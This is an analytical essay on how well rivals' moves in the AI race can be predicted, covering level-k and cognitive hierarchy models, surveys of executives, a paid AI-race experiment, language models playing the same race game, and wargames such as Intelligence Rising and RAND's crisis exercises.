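The case for chaos is weaker in the AI race because the payoffs are not random. In most models of the race, each lab chooses between going faster and slowing down, and the best responses do not cycle. A prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, and in the pausing game, if each lab expects the other to pause, both pause. Labs also share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, and aligned interests tend to produce several fixed points instead of chaos. The main obstacle to predicting whether labs will race is therefore still working out which equilibrium they will reach.

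Foster and Young's theorem requires only uncertain payoffs, not random ones in every cell of a large table, so it applies more directly to contests that resemble matching pennies. Such contests include a leader choosing a secret research direction that a follower wants to copy, and a security team deciding which systems to guard against a thief. A planner should expect to predict a rival's general pace better than its choice of target. The theorem assumes that players learn only from each other's moves. Labs can also learn from published plans, audits and former employees, and if these reveal a rival's payoffs, the argument no longer holds.

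Labs make big moves too rarely for chaos to matter much or for planners to learn much from them. Chaos describes what happens over many rounds, and Sanders and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500,000 steps, whereas a lab that makes two major decisions a year makes only ten in five years. In the example of the 1% grain of truth, the planner would need all five years to become 91% sure, even with a rival whose strategy never changed. Averages are not much more useful. If a lab pauses at 40% of its major decisions on average, and each decision is independent, a record of ten decisions will show between two and six pauses about 90% of the time. Smaller moves, such as price changes and product releases, are frequent enough to learn from, but they are weaker evidence of whether a lab would stop a training run.

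Prediction is harder still when the payoffs change. The results on learning and rational prediction all assume fixed payoffs, but growing capabilities change what a lab can gain or lose by racing. If racing against a paused rival becomes rewarding enough to turn the pausing game into a prisoner's dilemma, a forecast based on a perfect record of joint pauses will be wrong. Labs have good reason to discount old experience when payoffs change, and short memories do favour stability, but the point at which the labs settle then moves with the payoffs. Labs also change their own rules. A rival that had learned to rely on Anthropic's original promise to pause would have had to start learning again when the company dropped it.

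## How many steps ahead people reason

Foster and Young's players reason perfectly, so each one's forecast depends on the other's, and the reasoning has no natural end. Real people stop early, often after a step or two. A planner who knew how many steps a rival thinks ahead could predict its move by thinking one step further, without solving for an equilibrium or studying a long record of play. This would suit the AI race, where each lab makes few big decisions and nearly all of them are new to it.

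### Guessing two thirds of the average

Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, each player would do better by going a little lower.

The level-k model assumes that people reach their guess in steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, here picking at random, which gives an average guess of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players by guessing two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A player would need infinitely many steps to reach 0.

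The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the first experiment with this game in 1995. Her subjects guessed about 37 on average, with clusters near 33 and 22. Almost nobody chose 0, as Lin (2022) notes in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*. Anyone who had worked out the equilibrium of 0 and played it would have lost, because the target was two thirds of the average, or about 25.

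In the level-k model, each player thinks all the others reason exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong relaxed this assumption in the cognitive hierarchy model, where each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels and correctly judges the relative sizes of those levels. The share of players at level k is e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!, so the average number of steps, τ, determines the whole distribution. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. The table applies the model to the guessing game.

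| Level | Share of players | Guess in level-k | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random | random |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 and above | 7% | 10 or less | 22 to 23 |

The average guess in this hierarchy is 33.5, so the winning number is about 22. Even a player who thinks ten steps ahead guesses 22, because she knows that most of the others think far fewer steps ahead.

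Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game with less arithmetic. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is to ask for 20. A level-1 player then asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17.

In this game's mixed equilibrium, players randomize among requests from 15 to 20. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so each of the other requests must also earn 20 on average. Asking for 19 does so only if the rival asks for 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Half of all equilibrium requests are therefore between 17 and 20. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (Yi and Wei, 2024) reports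 that 84% of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects made choices corresponding to levels 0 to 3.

Thinking more than one step further than a rival can be a mistake. Yi and Wei model a market in which a profit-seeking firm competes with a supplier that tries to maximise social welfare. Welfare is highest when the supplier thinks exactly one step further than the firm, and moving away from that point in either direction never raises it.

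### From a crowd to a single rival

Both games allow a rough forecast of how a crowd will divide. A lab deciding whether to pause has a harder problem, because it faces a few specific rivals. It would need to know how many steps ahead each one reasons, and that number would have to stay the same from one situation to the next.

Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (2015), with 116 Ohio State University students who played ten games from two families. In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less, or by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number. A level 1 player picks 4, a level 2 player picks 3, a level 3 player picks 2, and anyone who thinks further ahead picks 1, which is the equilibrium. In the guessing games, each player has a permitted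 range and a target multiplier, such as 0.7, and earns more the closer her number is to that multiple of the other player's number.

The table shows how often the same student played at the same level in both of the games compared.

| Games compared | Same level | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting against guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

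A student's level in one game helps predict their level in similar games, but not across the two families, undercutting games and guessing games. The students' rankings didn't carry over either. If Anne reasoned further than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely to reason further than Anne in the guessing games. Five short tests of intelligence, memory and related skills generally failed to predict the students' levels. Some students reasoned further when they faced an opponent with high test scores, but Georganas and colleagues could not predict which ones would.

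A planner who predicted each of four rivals' levels with the best of these success rates, 57.6%, would get all four right about 11% of the time if the errors were independent.

Forecasts for a crowd are safer but also have limits. Georganas and colleagues found nearly the same spread of levels in each undercutting game, but the share of level-1 players ranged from 37% to 71% across the guessing games. When the experimenters changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the other player did, very few students chose it and overall behaviour hardly changed. Most of these students were probably not best-responding to any belief about the other player. Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k is one rule of thumb among several, and that simple payoff tables and instructions about best responses prompt people to use it. In an earlier study of the same kind of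 guessing game, where students first had to pass a test on best responses, levels carried over somewhat better, at 41.9% against 32.3% for random levels.

People may reason only a few steps ahead because they can't think further, or because they doubt that others can. Experiments with the "dirty faces" puzzle help to separate these explanations. Two players see each other's face but not their own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face, and then sees that its owner has not worked out that it is dirty, can conclude that her own face is dirty too. Lin reports that around half the subjects in two experiments failed at two steps of reasoning. Other researchers found failures even when the opponents were perfectly rational robots, so doubts about opponents can't fully explain them. Subjects who obtained their places through a market made fewer errors. They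 may be a better guide to how executives reason, because executives have also had to compete for their positions.

### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

Level-k can look more accurate than it is if researchers choose the mix of levels after seeing the data. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) give an example in *S Equilibrium*. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. A level-1 player chooses A and a level-2 player chooses B. If 37% of people choose A, a researcher can conclude that 37% are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, and could fit any other percentage the same way. The cognitive hierarchy formula is easier to refute and therefore more informative, since it requires the share choosing A to be between 50% and 62.5%.

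In their own experiments, Goeree and García-Pola rejected level-k's predictions of choices in most games and its predictions of beliefs in all of them. In two games with slightly different payoffs but the same level-k predictions, people held similar beliefs but made clearly different choices. Their alternative predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Sets that covered 5% of the possible outcomes contained 58% of the observed choices. This is better than guessing at random, but about two in five choices would still fall outside the range a planner was given.

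Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths (2025) trained a neural network on more than 90,000 human choices in over 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories did, and analyzing it showed that how well people reasoned about each other depended on how complicated the game was. Such a network is good for predicting how strangers will play an unfamiliar game of this kind, but AI labs haven't made thousands of comparable decisions to train one on.

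### Levels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 up defects, so researchers cannot distinguish those levels by the players' choices. Gill and Rosokha (2026) avoid this problem in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* by applying the level-k model to whole strategies for a repeated game.

The data come from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 repeated games against changing partners. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Before each game, students picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated what share of the other students had chosen each strategy. A level-0 player would pick a strategy at random. Students counted as level 1 if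 they expected the others to choose roughly at random and picked a strategy close to the best response. They counted as level 2 if they expected the others to choose as level-1 players would and picked a strategy close to the best response to that.

In the first game, 15% of the students fitted only level 1, 20% fitted only level 2, and 35% fitted both, because the two levels often imply similar choices. By the last game, the share fitting only level 2 had risen to 33%. About a third of the students fitted neither level in either game.

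The estimates were essential for telling the levels apart, because a student who always defects may think the others choose at random or be sure that they always defect too. The same problem arises with labs, since a decision to race does not reveal what a lab thinks of its rivals.

The reward for joint cooperation predicted students' opening moves better than their level of reasoning did. That reward was 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the group. Two students who both defected in a round got 25 points each, while a lone defector got 50 and the other player got 12. Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both levels to the one that matched their estimates more closely. At a reward of 32, 76% of level-1 students chose a strategy that opens with defection, and 84% of level-2 students chose to defect always. At a reward of 48, only 2% of level-1 students and no level-2 students opened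 with defection.

### Executives, bidders and officials

Executives have staff and more time than students in a laboratory, who decide in minutes with little at stake, so they might be expected to think further ahead. To see whether they do, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, used interviews with 101 managers about a recent price change or new product. They also asked another 47 executives how they would make decisions in a business simulation where competitors' actions strongly affected the results. Nobody prompted either group to talk about competitors. The table gives the combined results.

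| What managers mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Their own firm's costs, goals or capacity | 89% |
| Customers | 82% |
| Competitors' past or current behaviour | 56% |
| Competitors' future behaviour | 16% |
| Competitors' reactions to the decision itself | 6% |

Managers thought about rivals' reactions most when considering price changes. Still, only 5% mentioned those reactions when describing a past price decision, compared with 18% when describing how they would make a similar one in future.

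Montgomery and colleagues showed these figures to 96 other experienced managers, most of whom found them plausible. The managers attributed the neglect more to low returns than to the cost of the analysis. They explained that predictions about rivals are uncertain and that a decision based on internal figures is easier to defend inside the company. Only 2% suggested that competitors had little effect on each other. A manager may think about reactions without mentioning them in an interview, so 6% is probably too low. The figure also comes from ordinary product markets, and the few leading AI labs probably watch each other more closely.

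*McKinsey on Responding to Competition* quotes a summary of a 2008 McKinsey survey on how companies respond to a competitor's move. According to the summary, about half of them considered no more than one round of countermoves. They generally weighed three options or fewer and looked no more than two years ahead. The most common response was whatever seemed obvious, such as matching a price cut, and it often reached customers one or two sales cycles late.

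Field data show that some professionals reason further than others. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao (2011) studied which local telephone markets American firms entered after the industry opened to competition in 1996. Managers with more experience and better education tended to choose markets with fewer competitors. Managers' measured ability to anticipate competitors rose after weaker firms dropped out, which suggests that shallow reasoning matters most early in an industry's life. Yi and Wei report that a cognitive hierarchy model explains firms' bids in the Texas electricity market better than a Nash equilibrium does. Gill and Rosokha describe a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which petrol-station managers with greater cognitive skill charged higher prices. Han and colleagues explain this by arguing that level-2 managers foresee that rivals will respond to a price cut, while level-1 managers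 do not.

There is less evidence about people who make policy. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2014) compared 92 members of the US policy elite with 509 students. People who were better at anticipating others' responses over several rounds of a game were more willing to ratify a trade agreement, and the pattern was similar in both groups. The experiment measured attitudes to a trade agreement, so it is only weak evidence that officials who think further ahead would also be more willing to join an agreement on AI.

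To predict a particular company's moves, an analyst needs to know more than how many steps ahead it reasons. McKinsey Quarterly's *Getting into your competitor's head* recommends studying the assets the company has to protect and what its decision makers personally want. For example, when James McNerney left General Electric to run 3M in 2001, his belief in General Electric's management methods made it easy to guess that he would introduce them at 3M. Where such information is missing, the article advises companies to test their plans against several scenarios rather than forecast a rival's exact behaviour.

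A rival can seem irrational to someone who has misjudged what it wants. Horn's *Inside the Competitor's Mindset* reports a survey in which the median answer was that competitors act irrationally 26 to 50% of the time. Horn believes that competitors are not irrational. If he is right, many of those executives had misjudged what their rivals wanted, and a better estimate of how many steps ahead those rivals reason would not have helped them.

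### Five labs deciding whether to pause

Level-k predicts a single outcome in the pausing game with five labs, where equilibrium analysis allows several. A lab that races gets 4 whatever the others do, while a lab that pauses gets 10 if all five pause and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a level-0 lab is equally likely to pause or race. A level-1 lab with four rivals then thinks the chance that all of them pause is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Pausing is worth 0.6 on average, so the lab races. A level-2 lab expects its rivals to race, so it races too, as does every lab at a higher level. With only two labs, the single rival pauses half the time, so pausing is worth 5 on average and labs at level 1 and above pause. With three labs, the chance that both rivals pause falls to 25% and the value of pausing to 2.5, so labs at level 1 and above race.

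The forecast also depends on what a level-0 lab does. The table shows what every lab at level 1 or higher chooses. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 gives the same choices.

| Chance that a level-0 lab pauses | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Race | Race |
| 50% | Pause | Race |
| 70% | Pause | Race |
| 85% | Pause | Pause |
| 100% | Pause | Pause |

A forecaster using level-k must work out what the labs take to be a rival's default behaviour, rather than which equilibrium they will reach. This helps only if the default is easier to observe. For abstract payoff tables, modellers usually assume that the default player, called level-0, chooses at random, but this assumption does not suit every game. Georganas and colleagues note that in "hide-and-seek" games, where one player tries to guess which labelled option another has picked, level-k's good fit seems to depend on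 assuming that level-0 players prefer the options that stand out.

In the interviews, managers mentioned what competitors were doing now far more often than what they might do next, which suggests a different starting point for AI labs. If each lab assumes by default that the others will carry on as they are, and all of them are racing, then labs at every level of reasoning will race, even if there are only two. If the labs instead took their rivals' public calls for a slowdown at face value, labs at every level would pause.

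Five sensible labs can all end up racing in this example because each thinks the others might behave at random, even if none of them does. Gill and Rosokha point out that much of the research likewise assumes that level-0 players exist only in the minds of level-1 players. Thinking more steps ahead would not help the labs, because level-1 labs are already at an equilibrium and labs at higher levels stay there. In the guessing game, by contrast, every further step brings a player closer to 0.

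Whether a planner needs to know a rival's level depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the others do, so every lab at level 1 or above races, regardless of what is assumed about level-0 labs. In the pausing game, the prediction depends on that assumption but not on the rival's exact level.

The exact level matters most in contests that reward surprise. Suppose a leading lab wants to work on a different project from its follower, while the follower wants to copy the leader. Both are now on project A, and a level-0 lab stays where it is. A leader at level 1 moves to project B. A leader at level 2 also moves to B, because it expects a level-1 follower to stay on A. A leader at level 3 stays on A, because it expects a level-2 follower to predict the move to B and go there. A leader at level 4 also stays on A. A planner who mistakes level 2 for level 3 will prepare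 for the wrong project, and the results on individual students suggest that such mistakes would be common.

### What shallow reasoning makes predictable

Rivals that pay most attention to present conditions will probably keep doing what they are doing. In a later survey, McKinsey's *How companies can understand competitors' moves*, 82% of executives described their company's largest strategic move of the past year as a logical next step in its existing strategy. 61% said their company's biggest initiative of the past five years, excluding responses to competitors, continued in the same direction as before. Companies that had searched for a new strategy took an average of 7 months to decide on one and another 13 to carry it out. Only 23% of companies introduced their new strategy to the market without warning.

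These figures probably overstate how predictable companies are, because executives may remember a change of course as more logical than it looked from outside. A warning time of 20 months is also of little use when labs are only months apart. The companies that matter most may also be the hardest to predict. McKinsey found that firms already beating their financial targets were more likely than others to look for a new strategy, often to pre-empt a threat that outsiders could not yet see.

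Planners can also expect rivals to respond in kind. If companies answer a price cut with a price cut, labs will probably answer a new model or a large investment in computing power with one of their own. Planners can forecast this without estimating how rivals reason about them, because most rivals hardly reason about them.

The same habit leads companies to overlook reactions to their own moves. A lab that doubles its spending and compares the new total with what its rivals spend now will overestimate its lead if they then spend more too. An outsider can predict this mistake more easily than the lab can, and can treat the lab's forecast as too high.

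Ignoring rivals' reactions is dangerous when restraint depends on foreseeing them. The ceiling in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* holds only if labs foresee that their rivals will follow when they stop. With five labs, this takes several steps of reasoning. About half of the companies McKinsey studied looked no further than one round of countermoves, and about half of the subjects in the dirty-faces experiments failed when the problem required two steps of reasoning. Labs that reasoned no further than this could push the frontier past the ceiling even though each would rather stop.

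## Experiments and simulations of AI races

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play an online game in which players could gain speed by giving up safety, a choice that the guessing and undercutting games didn't offer. Their paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, examines what leads people to take risks in such a race. Other researchers have since had language models play the same game. Role-play exercises, in which people act as labs and governments, allow a much wider range of moves.

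### A race for a prize of £2

Each participant ran a company and faced one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After each round, both saw what the other had done and who was ahead. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied.

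Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Participants received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of £2 per 100 points, capped at £5. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Their average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

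Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They also expected participants' risk preferences to predict their choices in the race. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six options, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points, but this pick did not predict how they played.

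The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, and its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The gap from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that account for two players in a pair influencing each other. The groups also differed in other ways. The 10% group played months later, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

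### What theory predicts for this race

Suppose each player picks one action and sticks to it. Two safe players tie and expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one always wins, and gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points unless it loses them all to a setback. The table gives each player's expected points.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
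|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Joint safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is about 52% or more, because a player who switches to unsafe development then gets no more than the 59 that joint safety gives. Joint unsafe play is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is no more than about 92%, because a player who switches to safety gets only 5.4. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria at 60% and 90%, as in several models of the race. At 10%, only joint unsafe play is an equilibrium, and it gives both players slightly more than joint safety would, so that group faced no real dilemma.

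On average, people played neither equilibrium but mixed safe and unsafe moves, which sharply lowered their expected score when the risk was high. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who both choose unsafe development in the same five of nine rounds tie, and each faces a 50% risk and an expected score of 32 points instead of 59.

Real players can also react to each other, which changes the equilibria. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. With these strategies available, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player who opens with an unsafe move and then copies a rival who always plays safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player has only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected score of about 99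 points.

Unsafe play remains an equilibrium at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open safely and then copy each other. Against a rival that always plays unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, so it neither wins nor risks a setback. Its expected score is 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start.

The prediction therefore depends on which strategies the analyst includes. With the copying strategies, unsafe play should collapse as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but the experiment found no change. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population whose members imitate strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues rebuilt this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and found that its standard setting predicts 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%. To fit the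 human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a player would switch to a strategy worth 50 points more only 62% of the time. They chose that setting after seeing the results, so the fit does not count as a successful forecast.

### What did predict people's choices

After both hypotheses failed, the researchers searched the data for other patterns. They found three, which they label exploratory because such a search can turn up patterns that a new experiment would not repeat.

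The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Imitation may not explain all of this increase. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect of the opponent's move falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

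The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it disappears when players' opening moves are excluded. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because unsafe moves put players ahead, so many leaders were already inclined to take risks.

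Third, people whose first move was unsafe tended to play unsafely later, but this link also weakens once the analysis includes all the other factors.

Even together, these patterns are little help in predicting what a particular person will do next. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict people's moves from both players' previous moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Its average success rate on safe and unsafe moves was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Based on the experiment, a planner who takes risks first could expect somewhat more risk-taking from a rival. Economists find similar behavior in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many people copy the other player's last move, and companies often match a competitor's price cut.

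The finding that people ignored the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk is harder to apply to labs. Players could lose only a few pounds, and executives might pay more attention to a danger that could destroy their company. The game also protects whoever finishes second, so a player who feared a setback could avoid it by falling behind. Falling behind would not protect a lab in most models of the AI race, because a catastrophe hits every lab.

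### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Several were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano. Each model played against copies of itself, which gave 60 players per model to compare with 340 people. The second column of the table shows how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. The third shows how well the prediction program predicted later moves, again averaged over safe and unsafe ones.

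| Player | Unsafe choices | Success in predicting moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 53% |
| People | 56% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 81% |

The 50% for GPT-5-nano is misleading in one respect, because the model nearly always plays safe. A forecast of "safe" is therefore usually right, but the program cannot predict the rare unsafe moves.

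The models differed in how they responded to danger as well as in how often they took risks. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is also the pattern that gives two identical players the highest payoff. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk, then 72% and 54% as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano played unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

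People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and human players used all eleven. Among the GPT-5-nano players, 95% followed one of three patterns, and every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano took risks about as often as people did, but more than half of its players matched none of the patterns. A forecaster who used one of these models in place of human rivals could get the average right and still badly underestimate how much people's moves vary.

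The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These figures do not isolate the effect of extra competitors, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. In each round, the companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each safe company then loses 1 point. If every company is safe, each has a net gain of 1 point per round in a race of two, but a net loss of 0.2 in a race of five. The researchers also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

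In races with three or more companies, GPT-5-nano's position seemed to affect how often it played unsafe. It did so 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, and it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because the leading companies had got ahead by playing unsafe.

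### If labs or states delegate strategy to AI

Anyone who knew that a lab was following Claude Opus 5's choices in this game, and who could run the same model, could have predicted the lab's moves almost perfectly. A rival that delegates its decisions to a model could therefore be easier to anticipate than one run by a board of directors, whose members cannot be copied and tested.

A forecaster would also need to know the instructions given to a rival's model. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions describing the company's executive, on a six-step scale from cautious to risk-loving. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. A lab could keep such a sentence secret or change it overnight, so knowing which model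 a rival uses may help very little in predicting its moves.

Small changes in presentation can also affect how a model plays. The researchers presented the same race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as eight different stories. It never played unsafe in the technology story, but did so up to about a third of the time in others. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do far better, but the test shows that a sensible-looking move is poor evidence that a model has understood the situation. A government would want to check a model's understanding before taking its advice.

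If several labs relied on the same model with similar instructions, their choices would probably be correlated. This could make a joint pause easier. In the pausing game with five labs, if a lab's rivals always move together, the lab can justify pausing even when each rival is much less likely to pause. The correlation could also lead every lab to race at once. If a rival can simulate a lab's moves in advance, the lab has a reason to randomise them or hide its instructions, particularly in contests that reward surprise.

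*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Both sides chose their moves simultaneously, so each had to anticipate the other. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and over 300 turns. The paper describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated. But six games are too few to show which of two models is stronger. If two players are equal and there are no draws, one of them will win at least five of six games about 22% of the time. The scenarios also differed from game to game, to test whether the models adapted, so each situation was repeated even fewer times.

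### Intelligence Rising

Real labs can also poach staff, steal secrets, lobby governments and sign agreements. Role-play exercises allow such moves, but researchers can't control the conditions as tightly. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

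Four teams usually play, two as the US and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team divides its research effort between projects and takes up to two other actions, which it can describe in its own words and keep secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The game builds up to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

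Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. About half the games took place in the UK, and almost all the rest were online, elsewhere in Europe or in the United States.

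Some patterns recurred across games. Teams stole each other's AI models or research secrets in game after game. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research. They usually formed blocs with their own governments, and in quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

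No team in any of the games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that choice. Some players paused before their systems reached that level, and those games often ended better.

Other features of the games varied widely. In roughly a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to move against Taiwan. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In a large minority of games, the US and Chinese states competed directly instead of through companies. Players disagreed about how a newly elected Republican president would behave, and the facilitators took this disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be. Often several teams reached the final technology in the last turn, and dice determined whether it was safe.

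Some of the recurring patterns result largely from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually reacted too late. When teams had signed an agreement, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, a prompt that real signatories don't get. The game also stops after a fixed session, so a team that waits in the final turn gives up its chance to win and gains no future safety, whereas executives who expect to live with the consequences have more reason to wait.

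The evidence also relies on the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. If all 43 had been independent trials, the absence of any delay would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait. But the same three people ran every game, under nearly the same rules and for similar groups. The 7% applies to more games of Intelligence Rising and is not an estimate for real labs.

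A planner who had studied rivals through these games in 2020 would have been better prepared for the speed of the AI race than for which companies would lead it. The game's designers deliberately made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and that pace turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. But they gave the company roles to large firms, and they acknowledge that smaller start-ups went on to develop the most innovative systems. Anthropic has no team in the game, and OpenAI appears only through Microsoft's investment in it.

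### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, the research organisation behind two of the models of US–China competition, runs shorter exercises about sudden crises. According to RAND, participants act as a committee of senior US officials that recommends a response to the president. Girven, who describes the series, reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations.

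*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. One scenario, Two Moonshots, deals directly with a race. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

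Six sessions are too few to estimate how often a real administration would choose either course. An outcome that never occurred in six independent sessions could still have a probability as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The exercise is more useful for showing that a forecaster should find out what the officials in the room believe about first-mover advantage and loss of control. This fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to make both race.

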